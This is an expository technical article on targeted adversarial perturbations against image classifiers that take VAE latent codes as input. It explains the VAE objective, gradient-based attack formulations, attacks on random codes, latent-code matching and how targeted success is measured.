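# Targeted adversarial perturbations against classifiers that read a generative encoder

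## What is a classifier with a generative encoder in front of it?

An image classifier usually takes pixels as input and returns a label. Some classifiers instead take a short list of numbers that another network has computed from the image. If that network belongs to a generative model, which can rebuild images from such numbers or produce new ones, it is called a generative encoder. The numbers are called the latent code, written $z$, and the classifier that takes them as input is called the head. As with most neural networks, an attacker can compute a small change to the pixels that makes the encoder and head together produce a wrong label, and can often choose that label in advance.

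### A digit classifier built on a VAE

In *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*, Kos, Fischer and Song (2017) built such a system on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. They first trained a generative model, without labels, to compress each image's 784 pixel values into 50 numbers and rebuild the image from them. Then they froze the model's weights and trained a head on the 50-number codes, using labels. The head is small, with two hidden layers of 512 units and ten outputs, one per digit. It classified 98.05% of the validation images correctly, so the codes keep nearly all the information needed to tell the digits apart.

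The generative model in this example is a variational autoencoder (VAE) or a close relative. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the VAE. Like any autoencoder, it has two halves. The encoder turns an image $x$ into a code, and the decoder turns a code back into an image, called the reconstruction. Most of the digit results that Kos and colleagues print come from a VAE-GAN, which has the same form of encoder but measures reconstruction error using a second network that learns to distinguish real images from generated ones.

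What sets the VAE apart is that its encoder does not output one code per image. It outputs a normal distribution over codes, in the form of a mean and a standard deviation for every coordinate:

$$q_\phi(z\mid x)=\mathcal N\big(z;\ \mu_\phi(x),\ \mathrm{diag}(\sigma^2_\phi(x))\big)$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the encoder's weights. For a 50-number code, the encoder therefore outputs 100 numbers. The decoder, with weights $\theta$, likewise defines a distribution $p_\theta(x\mid z)$ over images given a code. The prior $p(z)$ is the distribution that codes should follow when no image is specified, usually a standard normal in every coordinate. To generate a new digit, one draws a code from the prior and decodes it.

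Training requires drawing a code at random from the encoder's distribution, and a random draw is awkward for gradient descent, because the sampled value has no obvious derivative with respect to the weights that produced the distribution. Kingma and Welling's remedy is the reparametrisation trick. Draw noise $\varepsilon$ from a standard normal first, then set

$$z=\mu_\phi(x)+\sigma_\phi(x)\odot\varepsilon$$

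where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The randomness now enters as an extra input, and $z$ is an ordinary differentiable function of the mean and the standard deviation. (It is also a differentiable function of the pixels, which is convenient for an attacker.)

After training, many users drop the noise and take the mean $\mu_\phi(x)$ as the code, as Kos and colleagues do in their main results. Others keep the random draw. "The code of an image" can therefore mean a fixed vector or a noisy one, and researchers have to specify which one the head received.

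### The training objective

Ideally one would choose the weights that make the training images as probable as possible under the model, that is, maximise $\log p_\theta(x)$. Computing that quantity means summing over every code that might have produced $x$, and for a neural decoder the sum is intractable. Kingma and Welling start from an identity instead:

$$\log p_\theta(x)=\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(z\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(z\mid x)\big)+\mathcal L(\theta,\phi;x)$$

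KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. It is never negative. So $\mathcal L$ can never exceed $\log p_\theta(x)$, and raising $\mathcal L$ raises a floor under the quantity one cares about. The common name for that floor, which Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, also use, is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. The gap between the floor and the true value is exactly the error the encoder makes in approximating $p_\theta(z\mid x)$, the true distribution of codes given the image. Written out, the ELBO has two terms:

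$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E_{q_\phi(z\mid x)}\big[\log p_\theta(x\mid z)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The expectation is the reconstruction term, which rewards codes from which the decoder can rebuild the image. The KL term penalizes the encoder for every departure from the prior. For normal distributions the penalty has a closed form, and each coordinate contributes $\tfrac12(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\log\sigma^2)$. A coordinate with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 adds no penalty, but it also carries no information, since every image would get the same distribution. A coordinate with mean 3 and standard deviation 0.1 contributes about 6.3.

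The two terms have opposing effects. Reconstruction alone would favour codes that are far apart and sharply defined, so that the decoder never confuses two images. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes the result as a fractured latent space, with every input at its own distant, narrow point. The KL term draws these points back towards the centre and makes their distributions overlap, which is meant to ensure that neighbouring codes decode to similar images. Neither term contains a label, so if the digits end up in separate regions of the code space, this is because images of the same digit resemble each other. The head has to rely on whatever separation results.

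### Three arrangements

The digit system above is an example of a head on a frozen encoder, where people train a generative model, fix it, and then fit a classifier to its codes. They do this for two reasons. One is that labels are scarce. Kingma, Rezende and colleagues (2014), in *Semi-supervised Learning with Deep Generative Models*, call their version M1. They train a VAE on all the data, labelled or not, then fit a standard classifier, such as a support vector machine, to the codes of the labelled part. Unlike Kos and colleagues, they train the classifier on random draws from the encoder's distribution. The hope is that a code with far fewer dimensions than the image, in which related images cluster, will need fewer labels to divide into classes. With only 100 labelled digits, an ordinary neural network in their comparison got about a quarter of the test images wrong. *Semi-Supervised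 Learning of Bearing Anomaly Detection via Deep Variational Autoencoders* (2019) applies M1 to faults in machine bearings, where most measurements are also unlabelled.

The other reason is compression. If a camera or server already stores images as the codes of a learned codec (a neural network trained to compress), decoding each one only to classify it wastes computation. *Towards Image Understanding from Deep Compression without Decoding* (2018) classifies the compressed representation itself. It argues that compression encoders have much the same architecture as recognition networks. In *DNN-Compressed Domain Visual Recognition with Feature Adaptation* (2023), the codec is a variational model whose code has one sixteenth of the image's height and width, so a 256 by 256 picture becomes a 16 by 16 grid with many channels. Because the code is already small, one design in the paper builds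 the head by removing the first 11 layers of ResNet, a standard image classifier. *Learning-Based Image Compression for Machines* (2024) reports that a standardisation effort led by JPEG aims at codecs whose compressed form can be used directly for such tasks. It also reports that an earlier texture classifier that worked on codes was less accurate than one that worked on decoded or original images.

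A different arrangement trains encoder and head together, with a limit on how much information about the image may pass through the code. The main example is the variational information bottleneck of Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*. Their training loss, which they minimise, is

$$\mathbb E\big[-\log q(y\mid z)\big]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z\mid x)\,\|\,r(z)\big)$$

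where $y$ is the correct label, $q(y\mid z)$ is the head, $p(z\mid x)$ is the encoder and $r(z)$ is a fixed standard normal. This is nearly the VAE objective with its sign reversed. The KL term is the same, now with an adjustable weight $\beta$, and the reward for rebuilding the image has become a reward for predicting its label. A larger $\beta$ squeezes more information out of the code. Alemi and colleagues expected this to help against attacks, because an encoder that maps an image to a spread of codes should make it harder for a small, peculiar change in the pixels to get through to the head. Strictly speaking their encoder is not generative, since nothing rebuilds the image from the code. It is close enough to a VAE that its results bear on the same question, with the difference that labels have shaped the encoder from the start.

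The remaining arrangement puts the classifier behind the decoder. The image passes through the encoder and decoder, and an ordinary classifier takes the reconstruction in place of the original, with the aim of cleaning the input. A code with few dimensions cannot represent everything in an image, so, as Kos and colleagues point out, it can remove some kinds of noise even when the network was not trained to do so. That noise might include adversarial changes. *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders* (Tabacof, Tavares and Valle, 2016) reports that in early work by Gu and colleagues, passing inputs through autoencoders improved resistance in some cases, but attacks with small distortions remained possible.

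To fool a head on the code, an attacker's change to the pixels has to persist through the encoder. To fool a classifier of reconstructions, it must also persist through the decoder in a form that the classifier still gets wrong.

### The attacker's goal and means

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input designed to make a model err while still resembling a valid input to a human. The attacked image is $x+\delta$, where $x$ is the original image and $\delta$ is the perturbation.

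An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label. In the best-known example, a network classifies a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after an imperceptible change, but any other wrong label would also have counted as success. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs a label that the attacker chose beforehand. Wiyatno and colleagues give the example of an attack that makes a system classify every face as George Clooney. When a classifier recognizes ten digits, an untargeted attack can succeed with any of nine wrong labels, while a targeted attack needs one specific label. On large label sets, an untargeted attack may also succeed trivially, for example by changing the label from Siberian husky to Alaskan malamute. An untargeted attack's success rate is therefore weak evidence of how often an attacker could have obtained a particular label.

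In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including the architecture and weights of both the encoder and the head, and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs. White-box access is often unrealistic, but it tests the worst case, and a defence is weak if it works only when the attacker doesn't know about it.

The size of $\delta$ must also be limited, since an attacker who may change everything can submit a picture of the target class. Two measures of size are the most common. Pixel values here run from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

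- The L2 norm is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. Turning one black pixel white gives an L2 norm of 1, and so does changing all 784 pixels of a digit by about 0.036 each.
- The L∞ norm is the largest single pixel change. The lone white pixel has an L∞ norm of 1, and the faint change spread over the whole image has one of only 0.036.

An L∞ limit of 0.1 lets the attacker change every pixel, but none by more than 0.1, while an L2 limit allows a few large changes or many small ones. Pixels must also stay within their valid range, between black and white. Tabacof and colleagues mention a stricter standard that allows only distortions smaller than the rounding error of the image format. In 8-bit images, neighbouring brightness levels are 1/255 apart, or about 0.004.

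The attacker in this report changes only the input image, not the encoder's weights, the head's weights or the training data. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Generative Models on Data* (2021), a survey, classifies such attacks as evasion attacks on encoders. Attacks that perturb the code itself are outside the subject. *LatentPoison* (Creswell, Bharath and Sengupta, 2017) and *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space* (2023) do this, which requires access to the encoder's output. Attacks that only use a VAE as a tool are also outside the subject. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), for example, searches the code space of the VAE in the image generator Stable Diffusion for a code that decodes to an adversarial image, but the classifier under attack takes that image's pixels as input.

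### What an attacker could gain

Kos and colleagues describe a scenario in which two people exchange images over a network. To save bandwidth, they share a trained VAE and transmit only latent codes, which the receiver decodes. The attacker has a copy of the VAE and cannot alter the data in transit, but can put a picture where the sender will find it, such as a kitten on a web page. If the sender likes the picture and sends its code, the receiver might decode it into a different image, such as a request to pay money into the attacker's bank account. Sender and receiver may also be separated by time rather than distance, as when a surveillance system compresses its video for storage and other software analyzes it later. That software would then analyze content the attacker chose.

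In the kitten story, only the attacker uses a classifier. The attacker trains a classifier head on the copied encoder, perturbs the image until the head outputs the target label, and hopes that the reconstruction changes along with it. Training the head requires only labelled examples of the target class and at least one other class. Fooling the head does not by itself show that the reconstruction will change.

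The surveillance case is closer to the compressed-image classifiers above. In it, the victim owns the head and acts on its label. If the software classifies codes without decoding them, which is where the saving comes from, there may be no reconstruction for a person to look at, and the wrong label directly affects any decision that depends on it.

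## How is a perturbation computed that moves the classifier to a chosen label?

An attacker who knows the weights of the encoder and the head can choose the perturbation by solving an optimisation problem. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) state the problem for image classifiers in general as finding the smallest $\delta$ for which the classifier outputs the target label $t$ and $x+\delta$ is still a valid image. Standard optimisers make little progress on the problem in this form, because almost any slight change to $\delta$ leaves the label unchanged and so doesn't show which direction to move in. The usual remedy is to replace the label with a loss that falls smoothly as the target's score rises relative to the other scores.

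### Two ways to write the problem

The penalised form adds the size of the perturbation to the loss:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \ \lambda\,D(x,\,x+\delta)\;+\;\ell\big(h(e(x+\delta)),\,t\big)$$

Here $e$ is the encoder, $h$ is the head, $D$ is a distance such as the L2 norm and $\ell$ is the loss. Kos and colleagues use this form. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight given to distortion. If it is too high, the best solution leaves the image almost untouched and keeps the old label, while a value that is too low lets the attack succeed with a larger change than it needed. Their attack on the digit classifier used a $\lambda$ of 0.001. If $D$ is the plain L2 norm, an extra unit of distortion, as much as turning a black pixel white, then adds only 0.001 to the objective, so it is worthwhile whenever it lowers the loss by more than that. The right value depends on the model and the data. For SVHN, a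 set of photographed house numbers, Kos and colleagues tried a range and settled on 0.00001, but still reported no effective value for the attack through the head.

Carlini and Wagner put their constant on the loss instead of the distance, minimising distance plus $c$ times the loss. *On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes using binary search to find the smallest $c$ that still produces the target label. Since the two problems are the same when $c=1/\lambda$, this corresponds to finding the largest $\lambda$ that still works. Tabacof and colleagues put their constant on the distortion, yet describe the usual choice for classifiers as the smallest constant that leads to success, which makes sense only for a constant on the loss.

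The constrained form fixes the allowed size in advance:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ \ell\big(h(e(x+\delta)),\,t\big)$$

From here on, $\eta$ denotes the random noise written as $\varepsilon$ in the description of the VAE, and $\varepsilon$ denotes the attack radius, as is standard. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses a constrained form for untargeted attacks, which maximise the loss on the correct label. A targeted attack instead minimises the loss on the chosen label, so the sign of every gradient step flips.

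A larger $\varepsilon$ makes the target label easier to reach but also makes the change easier to see. The constrained form does not penalise size within this radius, so the attack normally uses most of the allowed size, even when half would be enough for a given image. Its result shows whether the attack can reach the label within $\varepsilon$. The penalised form fits the perturbation to each image, but the perturbation's size is unknown until the optimiser finishes.

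Both forms also have to keep every pixel between 0 and 1. The simplest method is to clip after each update, setting values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. With an L∞ radius, the two limits combine into one interval per pixel, from $\max(0,x_i-\varepsilon)$ to $\min(1,x_i+\varepsilon)$. With an L2 radius, one can shrink $\delta$ to length $\varepsilon$ and then clip, because clipping never makes a pixel's change larger.

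Carlini and Wagner also use a change of variables, which *Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes. They write $x+\delta=\tfrac12(\tanh(w)+1)$ and optimise over $w$. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, any $w$ gives a valid image, so they can use an optimiser that doesn't support bounds. However, an exactly black pixel corresponds to $w=-\infty$, so the search has to start slightly inside the range of pixel values. *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders* (Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle, 2018) instead uses L-BFGS-B, an optimiser that accepts a lower and an upper bound for each variable.

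### One iteration

For example, an attacker might want the earlier digit classifier, with 784 pixels, a 50-number code and ten labels, to label a picture of a 4 as a 9. Each iteration has five steps.

1. Encode the current image $x+\delta$, taking the encoder's mean as the code.
2. Score the code. The head turns the 50 numbers into ten scores, called logits, one per digit. The digit with the highest logit is the label.
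3. Compute the loss. It is high while the logit for 9 trails the logit for 4.
4. Pass the gradient back. Differentiate the loss with respect to the ten logits, then the 50 code coordinates, then the 784 pixels. The result gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter.
5. Update $\delta$ against the gradient and restore the pixel limits and, if there is one, the radius.

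Step 4 is the chain rule. With $J_h$ for the 10-by-50 matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the code, and $J_e$ for the 50-by-784 matrix of derivatives of the code with respect to the pixels,

$$\nabla_x\,\ell \;=\; J_e^{\top}\,J_h^{\top}\,\nabla_s\,\ell$$

where $s$ is the vector of logits. Training a network uses the same backward pass, except that there the weights change and the images stay fixed. The gradient passes through the encoder even though its weights are frozen and its training involved no labels. The label information enters through $J_h$, and $J_e$ translates it into pixels.

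This loop doesn't run the decoder, which saves time. Kos and colleagues needed 277 seconds on average to compute 1,000 adversarial digits through the classifier head. An attack that targeted the reconstruction, and so also had to run the decoder at every iteration, took 734 seconds.

Two losses are common. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the target label. It keeps falling however confident the classifier becomes, so it never stops pushing. The other is a margin loss, one of several candidates that Carlini and Wagner compare:

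$$\max\Big(\max_{i\ne t}s_i-s_t,\ -\kappa\Big)$$

The loss measures how far the target class's score falls below the highest score of any other class. *Torchattacks* (2020), which documents a software library of attacks, describes the constant $\kappa$ as a confidence setting. The optimiser lowers the loss until the target leads by $\kappa$, after which the loss is flat. In the penalised form, only the distortion penalty then acts on the perturbation, pulling it towards zero. With $\kappa=0$, the result sits at the edge of the target's region, where rounding the pixels to 8 bits could undo it. A positive $\kappa$ makes this less likely but requires a larger perturbation.

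### One step, many steps and Adam

The cheapest attack computes a single gradient. The targeted form of the fast gradient sign method sets

$$x' = x-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell\big)$$

so every pixel moves by the full $\varepsilon$, up or down, according to the sign of its derivative. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, no other change within the same L∞ radius could lower it more. For a deep network the gradient at $x$ describes only the immediate neighbourhood, and a step of useful size can easily leave it. Carlini and Wagner note that its designers meant the method to be fast and did not claim that its perturbations were the smallest possible.

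Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{(k+1)}=\Pi\big(x^{(k)}-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x\,\ell(x^{(k)}))\big)$$

The projection $\Pi$ returns the image to the nearest point within the radius and the pixel limits. Attacks also commonly start from a random point inside the radius and repeat the whole run several times, keeping the best result. According to *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), most attacks benefit from restarts, particularly against models trained to be robust. The paper's own attack looks for the smallest perturbation and has no fixed radius to start in, so it samples new starting points at half the size of the best perturbation found so far.

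Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the final losses for a given image clustered tightly with no outliers, even though the perturbations themselves lay far apart. This is encouraging for PGD on generative encoders but not conclusive, because their attacks were untargeted and their models were ordinary classifiers, where the gradient does not first have to pass through an encoder trained for another purpose. A failed PGD run proves little, because an isolated solution may exist that gradients do not lead to.

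Adam, an optimiser widely used to train neural networks, keeps running averages of each pixel's gradient and squared gradient. The first average smooths the direction over recent iterations, and the second sets a separate step size for each pixel. Adam doesn't limit the perturbation to a fixed radius as PGD does, so it suits the penalised form, where the weight on the distortion penalty controls the perturbation's size. Kos and colleagues ran Adam for 1,000 iterations with a learning rate of 0.1. They also tried the one-step sign method, but its results were much weaker, so they used the longer optimisation for their main experiments.

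PGD suits comparisons of several encoders because it limits every attack to the same radius. Adam with a tuned $\lambda$ suits the search for the smallest change to one picture, but it requires many more iterations and a search over $\lambda$. The one-step method is mainly a quick check, because if it beats PGD on some model, something is wrong with the PGD run.

### When the code is random

Everything so far used the encoder's mean. That makes the code a fixed function of the image, and an attack that succeeds once succeeds every time. If the victim's head receives a random draw instead, the code is $\mu(x+\delta)+\sigma(x+\delta)\odot\eta$ with new noise $\eta$ each time the system runs. An attacker who optimises against one draw may find a perturbation that works only with that draw. The objective should be the average loss over the noise:

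$$\min_{\delta}\ \ \mathbb E_{\eta}\Big[\ell\big(h(\mu(x+\delta)+\sigma(x+\delta)\odot\eta),\,t\big)\Big]$$

This average can't be computed exactly for a neural head, but it is easy to estimate. The attacker draws the noise $K$ times, computes the gradient for each draw and averages the gradients before updating $\delta$. The reparametrisation trick makes these gradients computable. They now flow through the standard deviation as well as the mean, so the attacker can also make the code less noisy if that helps. The error of the averaged gradient is proportional to $1/\sqrt{K}$, so 100 draws give a tenth of the error of one draw.

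A sign-based attack has to average the derivative over many draws before taking its sign. Suppose that for some pixel the derivative is +3 on a quarter of the draws and −0.5 on the rest. Its average is +0.375, so the attacker should darken the pixel. But the sign is negative on three draws out of four, so an attack that takes the sign of one draw at a time will usually brighten it. More iterations do not correct the error, because the signs average to −0.5. Adam is less affected because its running average smooths the noise over many iterations, although its rescaling also introduces some bias.

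Wiyatno and colleagues count gradients obstructed by random operations as a form of gradient masking, so a random encoder may look robust only because the attack was noisy. Randomness can also make an encoder look weaker than it is. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) presents a random classifier that can decline to answer, and warns that even a clean image will probably be rejected at least once if it is evaluated often enough. If a head mislabels an unattacked image on 2% of draws, then 50 evaluations have about a 64% chance of containing at least one error. Counting an image as broken if any of 50 attacks works therefore partly measures luck. A fair test fixes the perturbation and then checks it on new draws.

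Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues handled randomness differently, by running 128 copies of each attack and averaging the distortions. This makes the measurement steadier but does not average gradients within an attack. In a separate check, Kos and colleagues used sampled codes and found that sampling changed the reconstructions only slightly in most of their examples and the attack still worked.

### A hand estimate of the smallest change

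It is possible to estimate how large a perturbation must be without running an attack. Let the margin be the logit of the current label minus the logit of the target label,

$$m(x)=s_{\text{current}}(x)-s_t(x)$$

and let $g=\nabla_x m(x)$ be its gradient with respect to the pixels, which comes from the same backward pass as before. For a small perturbation,

$$m(x+\delta)\approx m(x)+g\cdot\delta$$

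The two labels tie when the right-hand side is zero, so the attacker needs $g\cdot\delta=-m(x)$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that $|g\cdot\delta|$ is at most $\|g\|_2\,\|\delta\|_2$. The L2 norm of the perturbation therefore has to be at least

$$\|\delta\|_2=\frac{m(x)}{\|g\|_2},\qquad\text{reached by}\quad \delta=-\frac{m(x)}{\|g\|_2^2}\,g$$

If one measures size in L∞, the corresponding bound is $|g\cdot\delta|\le\|g\|_1\,\|\delta\|_\infty$, where the L1 norm $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values. Then

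$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\frac{m(x)}{\|g\|_1},\qquad\text{reached by}\quad \delta=-\frac{m(x)}{\|g\|_1}\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$$

which is the one-step sign attack with exactly the radius it needs.

In a two-pixel example, suppose the encoder outputs the code $z=(x_1,\,5x_2)$, and the head uses $z_1$ as the score of the current label and $z_2$ as the score of the target. The input $(1,0)$, one white pixel and one black, has the code $(1,0)$, so the current label's margin over the target is $z_1-z_2=1$. The gradient of this margin with respect to the code is $(1,-1)$. Backpropagating through the encoder multiplies the second entry by five, so the gradient with respect to the pixels is $g=(1,-5)$.

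The L2 norm of $g$ is $\sqrt{26}\approx5.10$, and the smallest change is $1/\sqrt{26}\approx0.196$. The perturbation itself is

$$\delta=-\tfrac{1}{26}(1,-5)\approx(-0.038,\ 0.192)$$

The new image is about $(0.962,\,0.192)$, so the current label's score is 0.962 and the target's is $5\times0.1923$, also about 0.962. Any further step in the same direction gives the target label. If the perturbation is measured in L∞ instead, the step size depends on the L1 norm of $g$, which is 6, so each pixel moves by $1/6\approx0.167$. The image becomes $(0.833,\,0.167)$, and both scores are 0.833.

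The optimal perturbation mostly changes the second pixel, which the encoder stretches. Brightening that pixel alone would take a change of 0.2, hardly more than the optimum, while darkening the first alone would take a change of 1. With the same head and an encoder that stretched neither pixel, $g$ would be $(1,-1)$ and the smallest L2 change would be 0.707, about 3.6 times the current optimum.

The estimate is exact here because every part of the toy system is linear. In a real system, $g$ changes as the image changes, so the true minimum may be smaller or larger than the estimate. DeepFool, an untargeted attack that Carlini and Wagner summarise, treats the network as linear, moves towards the solution of that simpler problem, and repeats with a new linear model until the label changes. With more than two labels, the target label must score higher than every other label, so one computes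 the estimate against each of them, and the largest is a lower bound under the linear model. Limits on pixel values can further increase the perturbation needed. Most pixels in an image of a handwritten digit are already black, so any part of $\delta$ that would darken them is unavailable.

There is some evidence that the linear picture is roughly accurate. Tabacof and colleagues attacked ordinary digit classifiers while varying the weight of the distortion penalty. The target label's probability seemed to jump suddenly at some level of distortion, but its logit followed a roughly straight line. The jump comes from converting scores to probabilities. With two labels, a margin of 4 gives the target a probability of about 2%, and a margin of −4 gives it 98%. Those classifiers took pixels as input, so the result does not directly apply to a classifier head that reads the output of a VAE encoder.

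### Matching a code without using the head

The attacker can also leave the head out. Pick a guide image $x_g$ that shows the target class, compute its code, and perturb $x$ until its own code comes close to that one:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \ \lambda\,D(x,\,x+\delta)\;+\;\Delta\big(e(x+\delta),\,e(x_g)\big)$$

where $\Delta$ measures the difference between two codes. The iteration is the same as before, except that the gradient starts at the code and passes only through the encoder.

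The idea comes from *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* by Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015), who showed that a nearly invisible change to a natural image can make its internal representation in an ordinary classifier resemble that of a quite different image, the guide. They limited each pixel's change to 10 levels out of 255 and minimised the Euclidean distance between the two images' activations in a chosen layer. The objective did not include the label, but the network gave the perturbed image the guide's label in 95 of 100 random pairs. When they replaced the network with its linear approximation at the starting image, this distance never fell below 80% of its original value, whereas the full iterative optimisation cut it to half or less for most layers. With low-resolution and hand-drawn images, they sometimes had to allow so much change that traces of the guide became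 visible.

Tabacof and colleagues brought the method to VAEs. They compared the encoder's output distributions for the two images, using the KL divergence. For the normal distributions of a VAE, each coordinate contributes

$$\log\frac{\sigma_g}{\sigma_a}+\frac{\sigma_a^2+(\mu_a-\mu_g)^2}{2\sigma_g^2}-\frac12$$

with $a$ for the attacked image and $g$ for the guide. The division by $\sigma_g^2$ means that a gap between the means counts most where the guide's code is precise. A gap of 0.5 adds 12.5 if $\sigma_g$ is 0.1, but only 0.125 if it is 1. Kos and colleagues used the plain L2 norm between mean codes, which treats both gaps alike. KL also depends on the order of the two distributions. Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2021), in *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks*, average the two orders and use the constrained form, with a norm of at most 1 for the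 perturbation.

The target can be something other than the code of a single image. *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016), which attacks the internal features of ordinary networks, allows any vector as the target. Kos and colleagues tried the average code of all training images of a digit. When the attacker can choose the guide, *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018) recommends an image from another class whose representation is already close to that of the image under attack, because a smaller perturbation is then enough. To apply this rule to a fixed target label, the attacker would search only the images of that class.

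If the code of $x+\delta$ matches the guide's exactly, any head must give both the same label, because the head receives only the code. This holds even for a head the attacker has never seen, which is an advantage against a system with a public codec and a private classifier. If the head receives random draws, the standard deviations must match too, which the KL divergence takes into account and an L2 distance between means does not. If the head mislabels the guide, it will give $x+\delta$ the same wrong label.

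An approximate match is enough if the guide's code lies well inside the target's region. Suppose the target leads by $m_g$ at the guide's code, and this lead can shrink by at most $L$ for each unit of distance in the code space. Then every code within $m_g/L$ of the guide's code gets the target label. In the two-pixel example, take $(0,1)$ as the guide. Its code is $(0,5)$, the target leads by 5, and the lead shrinks by at most $\sqrt2$ per unit, so any code within about 3.5 gets the target label. The original code is 5.1 away. An exact match needs $\delta=(-1,1)$, which turns the input into the guide. This perturbation has an L2 norm of 1.41, about seven times the 0.196 that was enough to change the label. Matching is easier with a real encoder that has 784 pixels and 50 code coordinates, because many different images share nearly the same code.

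The attack can fail when the limit on $\delta$ stops the code partway to its target, because the code may still be in the original class or may have entered a third one. It can also fail when the overall distance to the target is small, since L2 counts all coordinates equally and the head may depend heavily on the one that did not match. If the target is an average code and the class forms two separate clusters, the average can lie between them, where there are few or no images of that class. Some VAEs have several layers of codes. Kuzina and colleagues found that to attack such a model effectively they had to match only the upper layers, so a head that uses the lower layers may still output a different label.

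The guide can also be poorly chosen. In one experiment, Kos and colleagues used a single random image of each target digit as the guide. They judged the outcome after decoding the attacked code and encoding the reconstruction again, which is a harder test than applying the head directly. When the target was 8, the classifier mislabeled every image of eight of the nine other digits, but it labeled no image as an 8. When they replaced the single guide with the average code of all 8s, the classifier labeled at least some images of every source digit as 8s.

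## How is the success of such an attack measured?

Take $N$ images, none of which shows the target class, and perturb each of them. Let $y_i$ be the correct label of image $i$, $t$ the target label, and $\hat y_i$ the label that the head outputs for the perturbed image. The symbol $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The adversarial accuracy $A$, the hit rate $H$ and the matching rate $M$ are

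$$A=\frac1N\sum_i\mathbf 1[\hat y_i=y_i],\qquad H=\frac1N\sum_i\mathbf 1[\hat y_i=t],\qquad M=\frac{\sum_i\mathbf 1[\hat y_i=t]}{\sum_i\mathbf 1[\hat y_i\neq y_i]}$$

Accuracy is the share of images that keep their correct label, and the hit rate is the share that receive the target label. The matching rate looks only at the misclassified images and gives the share of them with the target label. Since no image belongs to the target class, every hit is also a misclassification. The numerator of $M$ is $NH$ and its denominator is $N(1-A)$, so

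$$H=(1-A)\,M$$

Suppose an attacker perturbs 100 images. The classifier still labels 40 of them correctly, gives 45 the target label and gives 15 some other wrong label. The accuracy is 40% and the hit rate is 45%. Of the 60 misclassified images, 45 have the target label, so the matching rate is 75%. The hit rate equals the error rate times the matching rate, or 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45.

An accuracy of 40% is compatible with any hit rate from 0% to 60%. If the attacker wanted 9s and all 60 misclassified images out of 100 were labelled as 5s, the targeted attack would have failed completely with the same accuracy. The matching rate can be high even when the hit rate is low. An attack that changes the labels of only two images out of 100, both to the target, has a matching rate of 100% and a hit rate of 2%. When the target was 0, Kos and colleagues reported an accuracy of 1.98% and a matching rate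 of 95.06%, which together give a hit rate of about 93%.

The matching rate also needs a baseline. With ten labels, an attack that spread its errors evenly over the nine wrong ones would match any given target 11% of the time. Real errors are less even. *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks with Training-free Hybrid Image Transformation* (2022) describes an untargeted attack that still made almost all the tested models tend to predict a few specific labels, such as "shower curtain". A researcher who picked the target after seeing such results could report a high matching rate for an untargeted attack.

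### Which images count

Images of the target class inflate the results if they stay in the sample. Suppose ten of them are added to the example and keep their label. Of the 110 images, 50 now have the correct label and 55 have the target label. The hit rate rises from 45% to 50%, and the matching rate, by the formula above, rises from 75% to 92% (55 of 60), because the ten added images count as hits although the head classified them correctly. Kos and colleagues leave such images out when they compute success rates.

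The measured success also depends on how images that the head misclassified before the attack are counted. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) computes the success rate only over initially correct images, but the adversarial accuracy over all images. Suppose that ten of the 100 images in the example were already wrong and stayed wrong. The attack then broke 50 of the other 90, a success rate of 55.6%, while 60% of all images have a wrong label. If $A_0$ is the accuracy without an attack and $S$ is this success rate, the adversarial accuracy is $A=A_0(1-S)$, here 0.9 × 0.444 = 0.40. The rate over initially correct images is better for judging the attack, and the rate over all images is better for judging the system. In a targeted test, the head may already have given some of the ten the target label, and counting those as hits would credit the attack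 with errors it did not cause.

### Names for the same quantity

"Hit rate" doesn't seem to be an established term for this setting. The closest wording is "hitting target class", from *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* by Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018). The hit rate equals the targeted success rate, a term used in the survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023). Wang's *Towards Transferable Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports a "targeted fooling rate", which is apparently the same measure, and *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* (2020) calls it "success rate". In *SAIPAS* (2025), however, "attack success rate" means the fooling rate, which counts any wrong label among the images the classifier initially labelled correctly. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) uses the same name for two formulas, one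 for each kind of attack.

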